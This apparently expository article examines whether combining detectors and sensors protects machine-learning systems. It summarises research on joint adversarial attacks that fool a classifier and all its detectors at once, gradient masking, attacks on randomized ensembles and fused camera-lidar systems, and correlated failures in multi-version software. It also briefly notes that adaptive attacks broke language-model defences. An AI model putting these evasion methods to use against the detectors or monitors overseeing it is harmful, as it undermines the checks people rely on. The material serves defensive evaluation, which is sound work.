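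where w₁ and w₂ are weights that the network learned in training. If the pattern changes the camera feature by Δ, the merged feature becomes

c′ = c + w₁Δ.

The lidar feature is still correct, but the later steps use only the merged feature, c. In an invented example, the camera has a weight of 0.3 and the lidar 0.7, both features equal 1 when an object is present, and the system reports an object when c is above 0.5. If the attacker pushes the camera feature down to −1, c falls from 1 to 0.4 and the system no longer reports the object, although the lidar has more than twice the camera's weight. If the system had instead used the same weights to average two scores limited to between 0 and 1, the camera could have lowered the result only to 0.7, and the system would still have reported the object.

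The attack also shows that adding a sensor can make a model more vulnerable. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, one of the six models, DeepInteraction, scores 0.692 with lidar alone and 0.699 with a camera added. The camera improved accuracy only slightly, but it allowed a printed pattern to cut an object's score from 0.658 to 0.110.

The effect of an attack also depends on how a model merges its features. When Cheng and colleagues put the pattern on the road surface, two of the six models became much less accurate on everything nearby, with one falling from 0.824 to 0.353. The other four were unaffected.

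A system can instead process each sensor's data separately and combine the results afterwards, as Apollo does. A pattern on a car then corrupts only the camera's result, and the outcome depends on how much weight the system gives it. This approach can still fail. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier attacks on the lidar alone succeeded against Apollo, and they suggest this was because Apollo gave the lidar's results more weight. A system could raise an alarm whenever its sensors disagree, but it would still have to select which result to use while the car is moving.

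An any-alarm rule, which accepts any object that either sensor reports, would settle that question, but it would also accept phantom objects that an attacker creates on purpose. Eykholt and colleagues stuck printed patterns on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs there in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. Under an any-alarm rule, fooling the camera alone could make a car brake for a stop sign that isn't there.

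The models that Cheng and colleagues attacked date from 2021 and 2022, so their scores may not describe current systems. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, still lists multi-sensor fusion as an "emerging threat".

### From a missed object to a driving error

Most of these experiments measure missed frames or detection scores. An attacker who wants a crash needs the car to do the wrong thing, which a high miss rate does not always cause.

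Suppose that a car films a stop sign in 100 frames as it approaches, and has to register the sign by frame 60 to stop in time. Attack A hides the sign in frames 1 to 60, so the car fails to stop in time. Attack B hides it in two of every three frames all the way, but the tracking software keeps an object on its list for a few frames after each detection, so the car stops. It stops even though the detector misses the sign in 67% of frames, against 60% under attack A. If the tracker were set to add an object only after two detections in a row, the same attack on the same detector would keep the sign off the list, and the car would drive past it.

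*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks on a car's detector harder, but that carefully made examples still get through. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a detector in isolation and called the effect on a complete control system an open question. Chen and colleagues doubted that many safety-critical systems use an off-the-shelf detector like the one they fooled.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tests three published attacks and four object detectors in a model of the whole driving system, including tracking, planning and control, and measures outcomes such as collision rates. The model runs in a closed loop, so the car's braking and steering change what the camera records next. The paper concludes that design limitations weakened the earlier attacks' effect on the system as a whole. As with the moving camera, the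 later stages gave some protection against attackers who had ignored them, and the paper goes on to propose SysAdv, an attack designed to take the rest of the driving system into account.

Cao and colleagues had already shown one attack causing a crash, though only in simulation. They ran Apollo at 30 kilometres an hour on a single-lane road with a cone in the middle of the lane. The car stopped in all 100 runs with an ordinary cone and hit the cone in all 100 runs with the altered one. According to the logs, neither the camera model nor the lidar model detected the altered cone in any frame, so the tracker never had a detection to carry forward.

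A real car might also have an automatic emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasound and does not depend on the fused result. Cao and colleagues expect crashes would still happen, and cite a study in which such brakes on popular cars failed to prevent crashes 60% of the time. They did not test this, or any other part of the attack, on a moving self-driving car, because of the cost and danger.

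## Attacks aimed at all the detectors at once

The altered traffic cone got past both a camera and a lidar because Cao and colleagues had optimised its shape against both. Some of the best results for ensembles come from tests in which the attacker did not optimise against all the detectors. In many of these tests, a classifier labels an image and the detectors decide whether somebody has tampered with it, so an attacker needs one image that gets the wrong label without setting off any detector.

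### Detectors that the attacker ignored

Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, combined three such detectors into a system called ENAD. All three measure how unusual the numbers are in a neural network's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the image and the label. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from the average for each class, LID uses the distances to the nearest clean examples, and OCSVM learns a boundary around the clean examples.

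Each detector produces one score per layer. ENAD multiplies each score by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the image is an attack. This is a form of averaging in which some scores count more than others.

The researchers tested ENAD in 24 settings, covering every combination of two networks, three sets of images and four attacks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives an attacked image a more suspicious score than a harmless one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. ENAD had or tied for the best result in 22 settings, and it helped most against the attacks that were hardest to detect. With one network on CIFAR-10, ENAD reached 89.4% against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label, while the best single detector reached 85.2%. ENAD did better because,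 in each pair of its detectors, a substantial number of attacked images set off only one.

All four attacks were designed to fool the classifier alone, not to lower the detectors' scores, so the attacker was static with respect to ENAD. Craighero and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on the classifier and detectors together still need study. They expect such different detectors to be difficult to fool simultaneously, but they did not test this.

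ENAD could do poorly even against a static attack if its weights had been set without examples of that attack. In a second experiment, the researchers set the weights using only FGSM, which alters an image in a single step, and then tested ENAD on the other three attacks. ENAD now had the highest AUROC in only 7 of 18 settings. In the worst case, it scored 60.3% against BIM, which is FGSM repeated in small steps, while the Mahalanobis detector alone scored 98.1%. LID scored 31.5% there, worse than guessing, and the weights learned from FGSM presumably gave it too much influence.

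### Turning several detectors into one target

An attacker can treat an any-alarm combination of detectors as a single detector. The system flags an image when the highest of the detectors' scores exceeds the threshold, so the attacker only has to bring that highest score down. He et al. did this in 2017, using a construction from earlier work by Carlini and Wagner that also combines the classifier with the detectors.

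Let F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's score for label i, with N labels in all. Let Dⱼ(x) be the score of detector j, shifted so that the detector flags the image when Dⱼ(x) is above 0. The highest score is

D(x) = maxⱼ Dⱼ(x).

The attacker then builds a new classifier G with N + 1 labels, where the extra label means "flagged":

G(x)ᵢ = F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N,

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ, where n = N.

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8, for "cat". If the highest detector score is 0.5, the extra label gets 1.5 × 8 = 12, which is more than "cat" has, so G's answer is "flagged". If the highest detector score is −0.25, the extra label gets 0.75 × 8 = 6, so G's answer is "cat". Therefore, if G gives an altered image a wrong ordinary label, the image has fooled the classifier and all the detectors.

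From here the attack is the same as on an undefended classifier. The attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(G(x′), t),

where J is a penalty that falls as G moves towards the wrong label t, and c sets how much that matters compared with keeping the change small. While an alarm is on, the search pushes down whichever detector is most suspicious. Once that detector's score falls below another's, the search starts working on the other one.

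### Three unrelated detectors

He and colleagues tried this on three detectors published by separate groups and known by their first authors' names. Gong's is a classifier trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. Metzen's does the same with values from the network's hidden layers. Feinman's estimates how common an image's hidden-layer values are among clean images.

On CIFAR-10, fooling the undefended classifier took an average L2 change of 0.11. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors at once, under an any-alarm rule, took 0.18, about 60% more. The larger change is still invisible. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, it comes to less than one step per value on the 255-step brightness scale.

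The researchers also say that fooling the combination required hardly more change to the input than fooling its strongest detector alone. If they are right, most of the 60% came from that one detector, but they don't give separate distances for the three. The attack assumed full knowledge of the classifier and the detectors.

They also tuned images on one detector at a time and checked how often these fooled the others.

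| Images tuned on | Fooled Gong's | Fooled Metzen's | Fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

At most 18% of the images tuned on Feinman's detector could have fooled all three detectors, so the three together blocked at least 82%, the figure given earlier. Feinman's detector was the weakest of the three, and images tuned on either of the others fooled it more than nine times out of ten. An operator who saw only the blocks might think it was doing well.

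An attacker who tuned images on Gong's detector would do much better. Since 43% of those images fooled Metzen's detector and 96% fooled Feinman's, between 39% and 43% must have fooled all three. For images tuned on Metzen's detector, the range is 43% to 51%. So the same combination would block about half of one set of attacks tuned on a single detector and more than four fifths of another, and neither figure measures how many joint attacks it would block.

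He and colleagues suggest that transfer explains why the combination added so little. Transfer does help an attacker who starts from Gong's or Metzen's detector. But a joint attack doesn't depend on it, because the attacker searches directly for images that fool every detector, even if images tuned on just one rarely fool the others.

### Components designed to work together

Nobody had designed those three detectors as a set. He and colleagues also attacked two defences whose parts were meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses.

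Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, runs a classifier on three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colours and one that has been smoothed. If the outputs differ too much, the system flags the image. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Xu's group reported 99.74% accuracy against static attacks, on a test set of half clean and half attacked images.

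He's group looked for images that would get the same wrong answer in all three versions. They succeeded with every image they tried, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the average L2 change. The undefended CIFAR-10 figure differs from the 0.11 above because the experiments used different networks.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
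| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with comparison | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images even scored as less suspicious than the clean originals. The score, which measures how much the classifier's answers differ, averaged 0.168 for the attacked images and 0.225 for the originals.

On CIFAR-10, the search for the smallest change that beats colour reduction alone must have missed better solutions. The table lists a change of 0.945 for colour reduction alone but only 0.601 for the combination. An image that beats the combination gets nearly the same wrong answer in all three versions, including the one with fewer colours, so it should normally beat colour reduction too. The smallest change that beats colour reduction therefore can't be much more than 0.601.

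Such distances are upper limits, because a better search may find a smaller change that also fools the classifier. Colour reduction makes searching hard because it rounds pixel values, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. He and colleagues worked around this by optimising without the rounding and checking after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier. In the preprint of their paper, they tried another method on the same MNIST defence, which also succeeded every time but with an average change of 7.49 instead of 3.86.

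The other defence, by Abbasi and Gagné, uses a generalist classifier trained on all the labels and many specialists, each trained on a subset of them. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a label agree on it, the system's confidence is high. Otherwise its confidence drops and it can reject the image. The attack summed a penalty for the generalist and each relevant specialist, so the search pushed all of them towards the same wrong label.

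This attack again worked on every MNIST image. In the published paper, the average change was 3.87, 6% more than the 3.65 for a single classifier that the attacker also had to fool with high confidence. The preprint gave an increase of 81%, but the 6% is the fairer comparison, because the 81% seems to come from comparing an attack that had to produce a chosen wrong label with an easier one that could produce any wrong label.

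### Searches that fail

If a search can miss the smallest change that fools a model, it can also miss every such change within the permitted limit. The defence then appears robust only because the attack failed. One common cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't point towards nearby images that would fool it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a severe case. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, feeds them to one network and takes label scores from several of its layers. It merges these with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and takes the third-highest for each label, so one or two badly fooled layers should not decide the result. This ensemble combines layers of a single classifier rather than separate detectors, but the attacker again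 has to fool enough of them with one image.

The table shows how often the classifier was right on 100 test images when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. AutoAttack is a standard package of attacks. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Plain gradient attack, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
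| The same, tuned on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

For each row from the fourth onwards, the researchers replaced CrossMax with a simple average, optimised images against that version and then tried them on the real defence. This worked better than attacking the real defence directly, because CrossMax masked the gradients. An attack on the whole ensemble can therefore still be a weak test of it.

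Zhang and colleagues also showed that a simple check would have exposed the problem. They retrained the network's final layer so that every image was certain to have a nearby image that fooled the network. When they ran the attack code from the defence's original evaluation, it found such an image only 60% of the time.

An attacker's mistake can also make a defence seem weaker than it is. This happened in the first version of Zhang's evaluation, where a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

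### Picking a member at random

Randomized ensembles, which pick one member at random to classify each image, can mislead an attacker in another way. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* traces the problem to APGD, the usual attack on them. APGD follows the average of the members' gradients, which may point towards the boundary of a classifier that isn't in the ensemble.

Suppose an ensemble has two members, and the attacker can move an image a distance of at most 1. Moving it 0.9 in one direction fools the first member, and moving it 0.9 at right angles to that fools the second. Either move fools one member, and therefore fools the ensemble half the time. The average gradient points diagonally between the two directions. A diagonal move of length 1 covers only 0.71 in each direction, so it fools neither member.

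If these two members were detectors under an any-alarm rule, the attacker would have to cross both boundaries at once, which takes a move of about 1.27. That is over the limit, so someone who saw the diagonal move fail and concluded that no attack within the limit works would be right about the any-alarm system but wrong about the randomized ensemble.

The paper's own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time. It moves the image towards each member's nearest boundary and keeps the move only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. On CIFAR-10, a single network trained on attacked images was right 45.7% of the time under attack. A randomized ensemble of this network and a second one scored 61.1% under APGD, an apparent gain of 15 points. Under ARC it scored 40.7%, 5 points below the single network. Restarting APGD from ten random points didn't reveal the weakness. When the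 researchers varied how often the ensemble picked each member, accuracy under ARC was highest when it always picked the first network, which is the same as having no ensemble.

Another experiment in the paper used three networks trained by a method called DVERGE to have different weaknesses. Attacks tuned on a network always beat it, but each network resisted about 87% of the attacks tuned on the others. Despite this low transfer, a randomized ensemble of the three was right only 14.9% of the time under ARC. Since each network was equally likely to be selected, the altered images must have fooled about 85% of the members on average. The networks therefore shared weaknesses that attacks on one member at a time had mostly missed.

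Randomness and gradient masking can also reinforce each other. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small image-cleaning network in front of a classifier and trained it briefly, which masked the gradients. The cleaning network hardly altered the image, so an attacker could tune images against the classifier alone and then send them through the full model. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one such model and for a randomized ensemble of three.

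| Attack | One model | Randomized ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from AutoAttack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Attack that ignores the cleaning network | 15.2% | 18.2% |

Randomizing raised the apparent robustness by 50 points, but the gain under the better attack was 3 points, within the margin of error. The best model that Boytsov and colleagues list from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, scored 71.1%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, so it could not have ranked the ensemble, but someone testing such a defence privately could easily have believed the 90.8% score.

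If an attacker may change every pixel to any value, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the whole image. It didn't under gradient attacks on the models with the cleaning network, which is a warning sign that the attacks missed images that would fool the models. It is also suspicious if an attack that only submits images and reads the scores does better than one that can also see the gradients, because the gradients give the attacker more information.

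### Security software

Detectors of malware and network intrusions often use decision trees. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, so its output changes in jumps and has no gradient for an attacker to follow. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested 12 classifiers for security tasks, which it counts as nine single models and three ensembles. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on a network intrusion dataset. The ZOO attack estimates gradients from the classifier's scores, while Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump search along the boundary between "flagged" and "not flagged".

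| Classifier | ZOO | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | 13.7% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Tree ensemble | 50.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Mixed ensemble (trees and neural networks) | 49.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Neural network ensemble | 39.2% | 57.6% | 65.6% |

ZOO beat a combination of trees much less often than it beat one tree. The other two attacks in the table beat the tree and mixed ensembles almost every time, which suggests that ZOO did worse because it had trouble searching. The neural network ensemble held up better against those two attacks, but FGSM, which uses gradients, beat it 98% of the time.

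The study's labels also don't cleanly separate single models from ensembles, because it counts a random forest, which combines many trees, as a single model. ZOO succeeded against the random forest less often than against any of the three models the study labels as ensembles.

The study also tested attackers it calls adaptive, using the word more loosely than usual. These attackers mixed several existing attack methods and adjusted the proportions to suit the target. They succeeded more than half the time against every ensemble. Most of the attacks altered lists of measurements, such as traffic statistics, under rules meant to keep the values realistic. The only attacks on actual files targeted a single neural network for detecting malware, so the study doesn't show how often someone could evade a combined detector with a working program.

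### Whether a costlier attack is a gain

A defender could still favour ensembles because a joint attack takes more work. The attacker has to know about every detector, or query the whole system many times, and then find a change that fools them all. Many attackers won't bother. Those who got past the commercial phishing detector described in the NIST taxonomy did so by cropping and blurring images. ENAD's results are good evidence that ensembles protect against attackers who ignore the detectors. Even if a careful attacker had access to Feinman's detector alone, the other two would catch at least 82% of the resulting images.

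Randomized ensembles offer a similar benefit against attackers who can only send queries. In Boytsov's experiments, a query-only attack called SQUARE cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 1%, but a randomized ensemble of three such classifiers was still 76% accurate. SQUARE tries random changes and keeps those that help, which are hard to identify when a different member may answer each query. The protection disappears if the attacker can compute gradients. A standard gradient attack cut the same ensemble's accuracy to 2%.

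The value of forcing an attacker to make larger changes depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change. If an image may change by at most 0.15, a defence that raises the change needed from 0.11 to 0.18 stops the average attack. The same defence achieves nothing if nobody looks at the image and it may change by 1. Attackers often have less freedom to change physical objects and working programs than pictures, because a traffic cone still has to look like a cone and malware still has to run.

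Computing time did little to limit attackers even in 2017, when He and colleagues needed at most three minutes per image. It limits them even less if they can reuse the result. A sticker or malicious file that took a day to design may work on thousands of targets, and other people can copy it without repeating the search. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted to the defence also broke most of the language-model defences they tested.

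A defender also has to work out how much of the added difficulty for the attacker comes from combining detectors. On MNIST, feature squeezing raised the change an attacker needed to make from 1.38 to 4.76, but reducing the colours alone raised it to 3.86. Adding the smoothed version and the comparison accounted for about a quarter of the increase. On CIFAR-10, the combination produced no measured gain over colour reduction alone.

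Finally, an estimate of how much effort an attack takes reflects only the easiest attack found so far. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used existing techniques to break most of the protection that "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" had seemed to offer. A defender who relies on attacks being difficult should at least have tried those techniques first.

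## Why miss rates do not multiply, and what extra layers cost in false alarms

A defender who has not tried a joint attack often has only each detector's miss rate for estimating how often a combination fails. Multiplying those rates is reliable only if the detectors miss attacks independently. In that case, two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% under an any-alarm rule.

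If miss rates multiplied, detectors would also need much less testing. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a survey of systems built from several versions of a program, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 consecutive tests without a failure, and 1 in a million requires about 4.6 million. If rates multiplied, a tester could run a few thousand tests on each of two components and claim a rate of 1 in a million for the pair.

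Miss rates multiply only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one detector does not change the probability that the other will miss the same input.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two layers that examine the same input. The share of attacks that both miss is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if they coincide more often than that, and negative if they coincide less often. The formula is exact. The covariance of two yes-or-no events is their joint rate minus p₁p₂, and dividing it by the two standard deviations, each of the form √(p(1 − p)), gives ρ.

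If both layers miss 10% of attacks, the square root comes to 0.09.

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Multiple of the independent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, and the relative increase is much larger when each layer misses fewer attacks. If each layer misses 1 attack in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both layers miss 1 in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, both miss about 101 in a million.

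A correlation well below 1 can also mean complete overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that ρ can't reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. Suppose one layer misses 30% of attacks, the other misses 5%, and the first misses everything the second does. Then the pair misses 5%, the same as the second layer alone, but ρ is only 0.35.

With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate the joint miss rate. In the earlier example with 20 inputs, the misses of A and B are almost uncorrelated, and C's are negatively correlated with both. Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that 2.25% of the inputs get past all three detectors, but 5% do, because all three miss input 6.

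### Why separately built components miss the same inputs

The best explanation of correlated misses comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports new interest in it, now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Some safety systems use two versions and let either one shut down the plant, which is an any-alarm rule.

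Programs written by teams who never spoke to each other do not necessarily fail independently, although that was the hope. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programs that different teams might write, and defined θ(x) as the share that fail on input x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a particular input x is θ(x)². Their joint failure rate over all inputs is the average of θ(x)², which is

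E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the product of the average failure rates. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless all inputs that occur are equally difficult. So if separate teams write programs in the same way, the programs will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning applies to detectors. Suppose each of two detectors misses a hard attack with probability 0.19 and an easy one with probability 0.01, and half of all attacks are hard. Each detector misses 10% of attacks overall. Both miss 3.61% of the hard attacks and 0.01% of the easy ones, so the joint miss rate is 1.81%, rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying the overall miss rates.

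These two detectors share no information, and their misses on any given attack are independent. But if the first detector misses an attack, there is a 95% chance that the attack was a hard one, which raises the second detector's chance of missing it from 10% to 18%. Multiplying the miss rates underestimates how often all the detectors miss, by a larger factor with each added detector. With five of these detectors, about 12 attacks in 100,000 would get past all of them, compared with the 1 in 100,000 calculated by multiplying.

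The error is larger still when a few inputs cause nearly all the failures. In an invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, no program fails on the input that makes up 99% of use, but most programs fail on some of the rest. A program chosen at random fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying gives a 0.0034% chance that two will fail together, but the true figure is 0.37%, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

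Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they tried several possibilities. In one, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and they calculated how many programs a majority vote would need to bring failures below one in a billion. If programs failed independently, 5 would be enough, but under their model it took 17. Adding voters can even make a majority vote worse, because on an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program. Under an any-alarm rule, adding detectors doesn't increase misses in this way.

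Even when programs rarely fail, their failures can still be strongly dependent, because the dependence comes from how much difficulty varies between inputs. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies similar reasoning to operating conditions. If two components both do worse under the same conditions, they will tend to fail together even though neither affects the other.

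Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose detector A misses 19% of one half of the attacks and 1% of the other half, and B does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% that independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller present such results as a theoretical possibility.

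Improving the components may also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Detectors could also become more alike if their developers all retrained them on the same list of missed attacks, because the attacks they still missed would be those not on the list.

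### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests.

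The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had gone through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. On average, a program failed on 702 of the million inputs.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

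The published counts also show how much a second or third program would have helped. The table gives averages over all pairs and all groups of three.

| System | Failures per million | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, fails only if both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three programs, majority vote | 37 | 1.1 |

A second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 2,000. The pair failed together about 36 times as often as multiplication predicts, but it was still far more reliable than one program. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

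The programs' individual failure rates poorly predicted which ones would work well together. Programs 6 and 8 in the table below came from Virginia, and programs 20 and 22 came from Irvine.

| Pair | Failures of each | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so the correlation between their failures, about 0.59, was the highest possible given their failure rates. Programs 6 and 22 were each less reliable than 8 or 20, and 22 was the worst of all 27, but they failed together on only 15 inputs. If each pair had worked whenever at least one of its programs did, the pair of weaker programs would have been more than 20 times as reliable as the other pair.

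Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and a preliminary analysis suggested that about half involved two or more programs. One shared mistake was overlooking that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the reference point at the end or in the middle. It caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. Four programs contained a different mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. That mistake made programs fail together on only eight inputs, so the same mistake doesn't always lead to the same failures.

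The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Compilers and testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Experience didn't prevent the overlap, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

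The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs and does not show that N-version programming is ineffective. Supporters of the method still attacked the paper, and the researchers complained of inaccurate statements about their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood and colleagues say that later experiments also found that failures coincided more often than they would if they were independent, and that every controlled experiment they knew of found multiple versions more reliable on average than single ones.

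More testing won't always show whether two components are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in systems that must almost never fail, because the failures are too rare to observe. Airbus used software diversity in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but according to Littlewood and colleagues, the certification of those aircraft did not rely on it.

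### When the attacker chooses the input

Littlewood and Strigini applied the difficulty model to security in 2004, with intrusion detectors as their example. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that detectors A and B miss attack x, and let P(x) be the probability that the next attack is x. The chance that both miss the next attack is

Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where Q_A and Q_B are the overall miss rates. This treats the two detectors' misses on a given attack as independent, once the description of the attack includes conditions such as network traffic.

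The algebra is the same as Littlewood and Miller's, but here attackers choose P(x), and they can change it after the defender has measured everything else.

The example with two types of attack shows what combining detectors can gain. Detector A misses 19% of type 1 attacks and 1% of type 2 attacks. In one pair, detector B is also weak against type 1. In the other pair, B is weak against type 2 instead.

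| Share of attacks that are type 1 | Both miss, same weakness | Both miss, opposite weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.19% |
| 50% | 1.81% | 0.19% |
| 100% | 3.61% | 0.19% |

If an attacker switches entirely to type 1, the joint miss rate doubles for the pair with the same weakness and stays the same for the other pair. The switch also removes the correlation, because all the attacks are now equally hard. The misses are then independent, and multiplying the miss rates gives the correct joint rate, but each detector in the pair with the same weakness now misses 19% of attacks. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't make a pair secure if the attacker has already found the type of attack that both detectors handle badly.

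An attacker who can search among individual inputs may do even better, because a successful search ends at an input where θ_A(x)θ_B(x) is high. This happened when He and colleagues attacked three detectors at once.

The parts of a defence can fail independently under one attack and together under another, so a single figure for their correlation is meaningful only for a specified attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system, any one of which can in principle keep the service going. If an attacker has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server, breaking into all of them takes about 13 times as much work as breaking into one. If all the servers contain the same flaw, breaking into the other 12 after the first takes hardly any extra work.

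Detectors, like programs, can fail because of unknown bugs, but they also have known limits that follow from what they look at. Littlewood and Strigini therefore think designers have a better chance of judging which detectors will miss the same attacks than which programs will fail together. They still expect detectors to miss attacks more often than the programs in the software experiments failed. They recommend "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

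They also give a condition under which multiplying is safe. If the defender can divide attacks into types so that at least one detector has a constant miss probability within each type, the covariance within each type is zero. The defender can then multiply the two miss rates for each type and average the products. In the example, the products are 3.61% for the hard attacks and 0.01% for the easy ones, both correct. This method requires separate measurements for each type, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that most published tests of intrusion detectors gave only averages.

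### A fixed budget of false alarms

Every detector added under an any-alarm rule brings its own false alarms. If five detectors each flag 1% of harmless inputs and their false alarms are independent, the share that at least one flags is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

Five independent filters, each like the one in the earlier example that refused ten thousand conversations a day, would together refuse nearly fifty thousand.

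Few operators would accept five times as many refusals, so a fair comparison holds the combined false-alarm rate constant. Keeping that rate at 1% means each of the five detectors can flag only about 0.2% of harmless inputs. Each therefore needs a higher threshold, which makes it miss more attacks.

How many more attacks a detector misses when it flags fewer harmless inputs depends on how far apart the scores of attacks and harmless inputs are. Suppose both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, and the average attack scores three standard deviations above the average harmless input. A detector that flags 1% of harmless inputs then catches 75% of attacks. If it flags 0.2%, it catches only 55%.

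The table shows what different numbers of such detectors catch under an any-alarm rule, with the combined false-alarm rate held at 1%. "Misses coincide" means all the detectors miss exactly the same attacks.

| Detectors | False-alarm rate of each | Each catches | Together, misses independent | Together, misses coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 66% | 89% | 66% |
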